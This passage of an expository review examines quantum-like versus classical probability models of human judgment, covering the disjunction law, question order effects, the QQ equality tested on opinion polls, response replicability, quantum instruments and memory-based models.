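The same limits apply to a quantum-like model in which learning the outcome is a projection and nothing else changes. The model's upper limit on cooperation gives one side of the disjunction law, and the same limit on defection gives the other. So the model can fit three such group rates only if a group of people who all follow the sure-thing principle could have produced them. It therefore cannot fit the rates in Shafir and Tversky's study, which prove that some people broke the principle.

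Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exclude experiments in which participants guess the outcome, so their argument does not apply to sorted trials. It matters most for the prisoner's dilemma and the gamble, and does not explain the gap between sorted and action-only trials.

### Players who are unsure

Nasu and Maruyama accept this argument if "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent actually does. But the law is then an identity and doesn't constrain how people decide. They prefer to read the phrase as referring to what the player expects. On that reading, the comparison tests whether players who have not heard the opponent's move behave like players who have.

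The usual model in ordinary probability divides players who don't know the other player's move into those who expect defection and those who expect cooperation, and assumes that each group defects at the same rate as players who have been told that move. Nasu and Maruyama point out that this treats an expectation as certainty and leaves out anyone who is unsure.

Their model gives each player a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they expect the opponent to defect, and sorts players into three groups by this number. The proof that it can match any three rates between 0 and 1 works by adjusting the middle group. For Shafir and Tversky's data, suppose that 10% of players are certain the opponent will cooperate and 10% are certain of defection. They defect at the known rates of .84 and .97. The middle 80% must then defect at a rate q that satisfies

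.10 × .84 + .10 × .97 + .80 × q = .63

which gives q = .56. Other divisions work too. The data require only that at least a quarter of the players are unsure, since .75 × .84 is .63 even if unsure players never defect.

The experiments did not measure q, so the modeller can choose it to fit the data. This makes the model more flexible than the quantum-like one, which cannot match these three rates exactly. The model also does not explain why unsure players would defect less often than players who are certain either way. Experimenters could test it by asking players how likely they thought defection was, then checking whether enough of them gave middling answers and whether those players cooperated more.

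### Answers that change a person's state

Sorted trials require a different kind of ordinary model. Tull and Ozawa distinguish models by how answering a question affects the person. In the models they call Bayesian, an answer reflects the mental state without changing it. All the answers a person might give then come from a single joint distribution, so asking for the category first cannot change how often people attack.

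Other ordinary models let the answer change the state. Tull and Ozawa give one with three states, which fits the 2009 data for narrow faces exactly. Every trial starts in an unsettled state. Naming the category moves the person to "good" with probability .17 or "bad" with probability .83, and the chance of attacking depends on the state:

| State | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| Unsettled | .69 |
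| Has said "good" | .41 |
| Has said "bad" | .63 |

On action-only trials, the person attacks from the unsettled state with probability .69. On trials where the person categorizes first, the total probability of attacking is .17 × .41 + .83 × .63 = .59. Wang and Busemeyer's proof does not apply, because the person who says "bad" was not already in the "bad" state. The model resembles the fifth state that Busemeyer and colleagues set aside because it could fit any result.

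Tull and Ozawa prove that a model of this kind exists for any data from questions asked in sequence, subject to one condition. Each state of the model is a possible record of the questions and answers so far, and this record determines the chance of each answer to the next question. The condition is that the answers to earlier questions do not depend on which questions come later. Participants who know what is coming might violate it, for example by sorting a face differently when they expect to have to act on it.

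The construction quickly becomes unwieldy. For a series of n yes-or-no questions that alternates between two topics, it uses 2ⁿ − 1 states, or three for two questions and 1,023 for ten. Its probabilities come directly from the data, so it does not predict the answers to a longer series.

### What a free phase explains

The three-state model has four adjustable numbers for four observed rates, so it restates the data without explaining them. The two-state quantum-like model has three adjustable numbers, and its free phase serves the same purpose as the attack rate of the unsettled state. The modeller calculates both the phase and that attack rate from the action-only trials. For the narrow faces in Tull and Ozawa's example, the phase is about 75 degrees, or 1.31 radians (the paper gives 1.31π by mistake).

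The two-state quantum-like model uses one fewer parameter because it assumes double stochasticity, but the wide-face data violate that assumption. Changing the phase cannot fix this, because the phase affects only the action-only rate. Even with a free phase, the model therefore cannot fit every possible result, and the results it rules out include ones that researchers have observed.

The belief-action entanglement model is more constrained than models that fit a separate phase for each condition. But it has as many free parameters as the Markov model, which fitted the second experiment better. One more parameter, for the reluctance to attack after calling a face bad, would let the Markov model also produce a gap between attack rates with and without categorization.

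Flexibility is also a problem for quantum-like models in general. Every ordinary model can be rewritten as a quantum-like one whose density matrices have zeros off the diagonal. If modellers may choose any rule for how answers change the state, quantum-like models can also fit any sequence of answers. Tull and Ozawa therefore consider comparing only simple models, Bayesian ones against those that use projection. Under this restriction, projection can produce interference that the Bayesian models cannot. But the restriction excludes ordinary models in which answering a question changes a person's mind, and psychologists have no obvious reason to exclude them.

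Predicting new conditions is a better test of a model than fitting old ones, but the quantum-like model's small advantage at new reward rates depended heavily on how each model represented the payoffs. Another argument for the quantum-like model is that its supporters have applied the same rules to several tasks. Fisher and colleagues concede that ordinary probability has no comparably unified account, and that researchers have built a separate model for each effect. This is a good reason to keep testing quantum-like models, and it would be a stronger one if parameters estimated in one task correctly predicted behaviour in another.

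### Joint decisions

Tull and Ozawa conclude that, if modellers may use any rule for how answers change the state, only experiments on joint decisions could strictly rule out an explanation within ordinary probability. In these experiments, a person answers two questions in parallel about separate aspects of their mental state. In an ordinary model, the probability of each answer depends only on its own question and its own part of a shared hidden state.

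The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that such models limit how strongly the answers can be correlated. In a widely used version of his result, there are two possible questions on each side, A or A′ and B or B′, and each answer counts as +1 or −1. If the hidden state fixes all four answers, then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One bracket is always zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the total is +2 or −2. The average over many people therefore lies between −2 and 2, however many hidden states the model has. The same limits hold when answers depend on chance, because the average then only mixes these cases. In quantum theory, the corresponding value can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

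The limit applies only if the question on one side does not affect the answer on the other. Physicists can separate two particles by a large distance, but here both answers come from one person, who may well take both questions into account. Experimenters would at least have to check that the answer rates on one side do not depend on the question asked on the other. The current face task cannot provide the test because it has only one category question and one choice of action.

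Even a total above 2 would not be evidence for projection specifically, because the test uses the Born rule to predict two answers given together and does not involve the state after an answer.

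## Several updates in a row

A person's answer to a question depends on the state that their previous answer left, so a series of questions tests the Lüders rule more directly than a single question. The rule predicts that the order of incompatible questions matters.

Suppose a person's belief state points at 0 degrees in a plane. "Yes" to question A lies at 30 degrees, and "yes" to question B lies at 60 degrees. The "no" answers lie at right angles to these, at 120 and 150 degrees. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the state and the answer's direction.

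If A comes first, the person says yes with probability cos² 30° = .75, and the belief state moves to the 30-degree direction. "Yes" to B is then another 30 degrees away, so two yeses have probability .75 × .75 = .56. If B comes first, its "yes" is 60 degrees away and has probability .25. "Yes" to A then has probability .75, so two yeses have probability .25 × .75 = .19.

| Answers | A first | B first |
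|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | .56 | .19 |
| Yes to A, no to B | .19 | .19 |
| No to A, yes to B | .06 | .06 |
| No to both | .19 | .56 |

In ordinary probability, the probability of "yes to both" does not depend on the order and cannot exceed .25, the probability of "yes" to B alone. Projection gives .56 when A comes first.

A Bayesian who learns two facts reaches the same beliefs in either order. A person who updates by projection ends with a belief state at 60 degrees if they learned B last and at 30 degrees if they learned A last. If "yes" to a third question lies at 0 degrees, its probability is .25 in the first case and .75 in the second.

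### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived a prediction that holds for any starting state and any angle between the questions. They named it the QQ equality, after their "quantum question order" model. When one yes-or-no question directly follows another, the probability that the two answers differ is the same in both orders:

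p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes)

In the example, both sums are .19 + .06 = .25. They are equal because, in a plane, whatever the person answers first, the same answer to the other question is 30 degrees away and the opposite answer is 60 degrees away, so the person switches with probability .25.

The proof for larger spaces takes four steps. Let P and Q be the projectors for "yes" to A and "yes" to B, so 1 − P and 1 − Q are the projectors for "no".

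1. If A comes first, the probability of two yeses is ‖QPψ‖², which is the overlap of ψ with PQPψ.
2. The probability of two noes is the overlap of ψ with (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P)ψ. Multiplying out the three brackets gives 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP − PQP.
3. Adding the two cases cancels PQP and leaves 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.
4. Swapping P and Q does not change this expression. The probability of giving the same answer twice is therefore the same in both orders, and so is the probability of giving different answers.

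The equality has no adjustable parameters. Because it holds for each person, it also holds for the average of a group whose members have different beliefs.

The proof depends on the Lüders rule, and the equality can fail under von Neumann's rule. Suppose "yes" to A corresponds to a plane, "yes" to B corresponds to the equal combination of the plane's two axes, and the person's state is that combination. Under the Lüders rule, the person says yes to both questions in either order. Under von Neumann's rule, the probability that the two answers differ is .5 if A comes first and 0 if B does.

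### Tests on opinion polls

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half of them heard the Clinton question first. When each man's question came first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When it came second, the figures were 57% and 60%. Among the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions, the answers were:

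| Said to be honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | .4899 | .5625 |
| Only Clinton | .0447 | .0255 |
| Only Gore | .1767 | .1991 |
| Neither | .2886 | .2130 |
| Different answers in total | .2214 | .2246 |

The share who trusted both men was seven percentage points higher when Gore came first, but the share who gave different answers about the two changed by only 0.3 points. The standard error of that change is about 3 points, so this poll alone could not have detected a small violation.

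Wang and Busemeyer also found differences of .003 in a poll about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole and .019 in one about racial hostility. In two laboratory experiments of their own, the differences were .076 and .043. These were not significant either, but each experiment had only about 225 participants, too few to rule out violations of that size.

The equality failed by .15, more than five standard errors, in a poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Before each question, the interviewers explained the gambling scandal that had excluded that player. The second question therefore came with new information, whereas the proof assumes that only the first answer changes the person's state. This is a good reason to expect a failure, but Wang and Busemeyer gave it after the poll's results were public.

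Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, extended the test to 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and found strong support for the equality. According to Inside Science, 66 of these were Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011, and the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back. As the researchers had predicted, it failed in a survey with a third question between the two.

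This is the best evidence for projection as a model of how answering changes beliefs, because the researchers fitted nothing to the data. But a survey in which question order makes no difference satisfies the equality automatically, so only surveys with order effects test it.

The same data rule out the simple version in which each answer is a single direction. In the plane, that version requires the second answer to match the first with the same probability, whichever question comes first and whichever answer is given. In the Clinton–Gore poll, this probability was .92 after "yes" to Clinton, .62 after "no" to Clinton, .74 after "yes" to Gore and .89 after "no" to Gore. *On the empirical adequacy of quantum-like models of judgment* (Boyer-Kassem, 2015) reports that models with one-dimensional answers fail such tests on existing data. These failures don't rule out Wang and Busemeyer's equality,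 which also holds when answers correspond to larger subspaces.

### Ordinary models that satisfy the equality

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* treats the QQ equality as a signature of quantum-like structure. Wang and Busemeyer argue that ordinary models do not generally predict it. A Bayesian model can produce order effects only by treating the order as an additional event, which merely redescribes the data. A Markov model that remembers past answers can also produce them, but its probabilities need not satisfy the equality.

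"Not generally" leaves room for particular ordinary models that do. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2020), in *Modeling combination of question order effect, response replicability effect, and QQ-equality*, wrote one in quantum notation, but it works just as well in ordinary probability. Everyone begins with a definite opinion on both questions and belongs to one of three types:

- Steady people keep both opinions whatever they answer.
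- Consistent people, after answering one question, change their opinion on the other to match.
- Contrary people change it to the opposite.

Order effects come from the consistent and contrary types. For example, a consistent person who trusts Gore but not Clinton says yes twice if Gore comes first and no twice if Clinton does. But the order never affects whether someone's two answers differ. Steady people give different answers only if their opinions differ, consistent people never do, and contrary people always do. The equality therefore holds exactly, without superposition or interference.

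Ozawa and Khrennikov reproduced each figure in the Clinton–Gore poll to within 0.75%, which is the size of the adjustment they made to the data so that the equality held exactly. Their formulas imply that about 60% of the respondents were steady, 33% consistent and 7% contrary. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has five adjustable numbers and the poll has only five independent rates once the equality holds.

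The model fails on the racial hostility poll if a person's type is unrelated to their opinions. In that poll, 42% answered "many" or "almost all" to question A when it came first, and 54% when it came second. For question B, the figures were 46% and 56%. When A comes second, the model predicts that 42% of steady people, 46% of consistent people and 100 − 46 = 54% of contrary people give one of those answers to it. Reaching 54% overall would require everyone to be contrary, yet about 80% of respondents gave the same answer to both questions.

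Letting a person's type depend on their opinions removes the problem, but at least 12% of people would have to be contrary and initially disagree with both statements. Ozawa and Khrennikov acknowledge that the types then become hard to interpret and that the model can probably fit any data that satisfy the equality. Projection predicts the equality for every pair of questions, while an ordinary model can also satisfy it, but only with the right kind of symmetry built in.

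### Asking the first question again

If the person in the example says yes to A and is immediately asked A again, projection predicts a second yes with certainty. If B is asked in between, the person may reverse the first answer. After "yes" to B, their belief state is at 60 degrees and they say yes to A with probability .75. After "no" to B, it is at 150 degrees and the probability of yes to A is .25. Averaged over both answers to B, the person repeats the first answer with probability .75 × .75 + .25 × .25 = .625 and reverses it with probability .375.

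Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, find this implausible for questions such as whether Clinton is honest. They allow for exceptions: someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after hearing the question "Do you want to lose weight?" For many questions, though, they expect people to repeat themselves. They prove that projection cannot combine this with order effects:

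1. Suppose that a person who says yes to A and then yes to B always says yes to A again. The state after the first two answers, QPψ, must then already lie in the "yes to A" subspace, so projecting it with P changes nothing and PQPψ = QPψ.
2. If this holds for a starting state and all states close to it, it holds for every state, so PQP = QP.
3. Reversing the order of the projectors on both sides gives PQP = PQ, so PQ = QP and the questions are compatible.
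4. Compatible questions have no order effects.

The researchers justify step 2 by arguing that a psychological property should not disappear when someone's beliefs differ very slightly. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues cite a later proof by Ozawa and Khrennikov that makes this assumption unnecessary. If answers are certain to repeat in both A-B-A and B-A-B sequences, even for a single starting state, the questions behave as compatible in that state.

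Khrennikov and colleagues also tried a common generalisation of projection that allows noisy measurements. It does not help, because noise would make people change their answers even when asked the same question twice in a row. If people must give the same answer when a question is immediately repeated, the measurement has to be an ordinary projection.

There is little data on the other half of the conflict, the claim that people repeat their earlier answers. Khrennikov and colleagues could not cite a systematic study, and *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) notes that the claim still lacked clear experimental confirmation. In a 2017 experiment by Busemeyer and Wang, some participants changed their first answer after an intervening question and others repeated it, but the result is disputed because the instructions told participants to reconsider. Better experiments could therefore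 weaken the objection to projection, but projection would still have a problem if even a substantial minority always repeated their answers.

An obvious explanation is that people remember what they said and don't want to contradict themselves. Experimenters have long inserted filler questions to prevent this. Khrennikov and colleagues reply that a quantum-like modeller who appeals to memory must explain why memory doesn't interfere in the cases where projection works, and why psychologists need quantum theory if everyday explanations are enough.

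### Quantum instruments

One response is to keep the Born rule but replace the Lüders rule. An instrument is a rule that gives both the probability of each answer and the state that follows it. Projection is one instrument, and many others give the same answer probabilities but leave the person in a different state. Physicists developed the theory of instruments in the 1970s because devices that measure the same quantity can disturb a system in different ways.

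Ozawa and Khrennikov first used instruments to combine order effects with repeated answers in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (2019). Everyone in that model was contrary, so nobody could give the same answer to both questions. Ehtibar Dzhafarov, who had co-written the 2014 proof, asked whether the approach was consistent with the QQ equality. Ozawa and Khrennikov responded with the model of three types.

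The quantum-like version of the model has twelve basis states, one for each combination of an opinion on A, an opinion on B and a type. Answering a question reveals the person's current opinion on it and may change the other opinion. For example, the consistent person who trusts Gore but not Clinton says no to the Clinton question and stops trusting Gore. They then say no to the Gore question. Their opinion of Clinton already matches, so nothing changes, and they say no to the Clinton question again. For every type, the two opinions fit the type's rule after the first answer, so later answers change neither.

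The two questions are compatible in this model, since a person can hold definite opinions on both at once. The order effects arise because the changes that follow the answers do not commute. The 2014 proof, in which compatible questions always give the same joint probabilities in either order, therefore does not apply to this model.

The model keeps the Born rule and the certainty that a question repeated immediately gets the same answer, but little else of the Lüders rule. Consistent and contrary people move to states that projection would not produce. Even for steady people, answering A turns a superposition of opinions on B into a mixture, as under von Neumann's rule. Ozawa and Khrennikov prove that superpositions never affect the answers, because every starting state behaves like an ordinary probability distribution over the twelve basis states. Tull and Ozawa therefore cite the model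 as part of the evidence that even simple deterministic models within ordinary probability can produce all of these effects together.

Not all instruments predict the QQ equality. Suppose people change their opinion of Gore to match their answer about Clinton, but never the reverse. If Clinton comes first, their two answers always match, and if Gore comes first, the answers differ whenever the original opinions did. The three types satisfy the equality only because each question influences the other in the same way.

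Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, propose a class of measurements for psychology that are repeatable but not projective. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) gives up the Born rule as well, using a more general model that can also combine question order effects with response replicability.

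### A memory of earlier answers

The other response keeps projection and adds a memory, as in a model Busemeyer proposed in 2023. The model treats the questions as incompatible, updates beliefs by the Lüders rule, and keeps a separate record of each answer. When a question comes up again, some people make a new judgment and others copy their recorded answer. If half the people in the example did each, the share repeating their first answer to A would be .5 × 1 + .5 × .625 ≈ .81.

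In 2025, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues proposed a new version in which one rule covers both first and repeated questions. The belief state lies in a plane with one pair of axes for A and another for B. A separate memory has an entry for each question, marked "yes", "no" or blank. If the entry is blank, the person answers from their beliefs, the Lüders rule updates the belief state, and the answer goes into memory. If the entry is filled, the person repeats the recorded answer and their beliefs don't change.

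In the example, the person starts at 0 degrees with both entries blank. They say yes to A (probability .75), move to 30 degrees and record "yes". They then say yes to B (probability .75), move to 60 degrees and record that too. When they hear A again, they are certain to say yes, although their beliefs alone would make the probability .75. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues suggest that such people remember agreeing with a statement but now have some doubt about it.

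Memory is blank for both questions at the start, so the first two answers have exactly the probabilities that projection gives them. The QQ equality therefore still follows in both memory models, without any assumption about types of people. Because the 2025 version still represents beliefs in a plane, it requires the same chance of switching after every answer, which the Clinton–Gore poll contradicts. A larger belief space would fix this without changing how the memory works.

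| Model | Update after an answer | QQ equality | Answers in A, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Lüders rule every time | Follows for any two questions | Can be reversed |
| Instruments with three types | The opinion on the other question stays, matches the answer or opposes it | Follows from the symmetry of the types | Always repeated |
| Busemeyer's 2023 memory model | Lüders rule for judgements, with some people copying old answers | Follows for the first two answers | Repeated by some people |
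| The 2025 memory model | Lüders rule the first time, recall afterwards | Follows for the first two answers | Always repeated |

The memory models partly answer the challenge from Khrennikov and colleagues. They use memory to explain why people repeat their earlier answers, and projection to explain the order effects and the equality. But the recorded answers are definite and follow ordinary rules, so the part of these models that solves the problem does not use quantum probability.

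Experiments could distinguish the repairs. In the instrument model, people repeat their first answer because their opinion has not changed, so forgetting the answer should make no difference. In the memory models, people who forget their first answer should start to reverse it. A long series of filler questions would test this if the fillers did not change their beliefs about A and B. Confidence ratings could also separate the models, because the 2025 model predicts that people can repeat an answer they have come to doubt, whereas in the instrument model opinions and answers stay in agreement.
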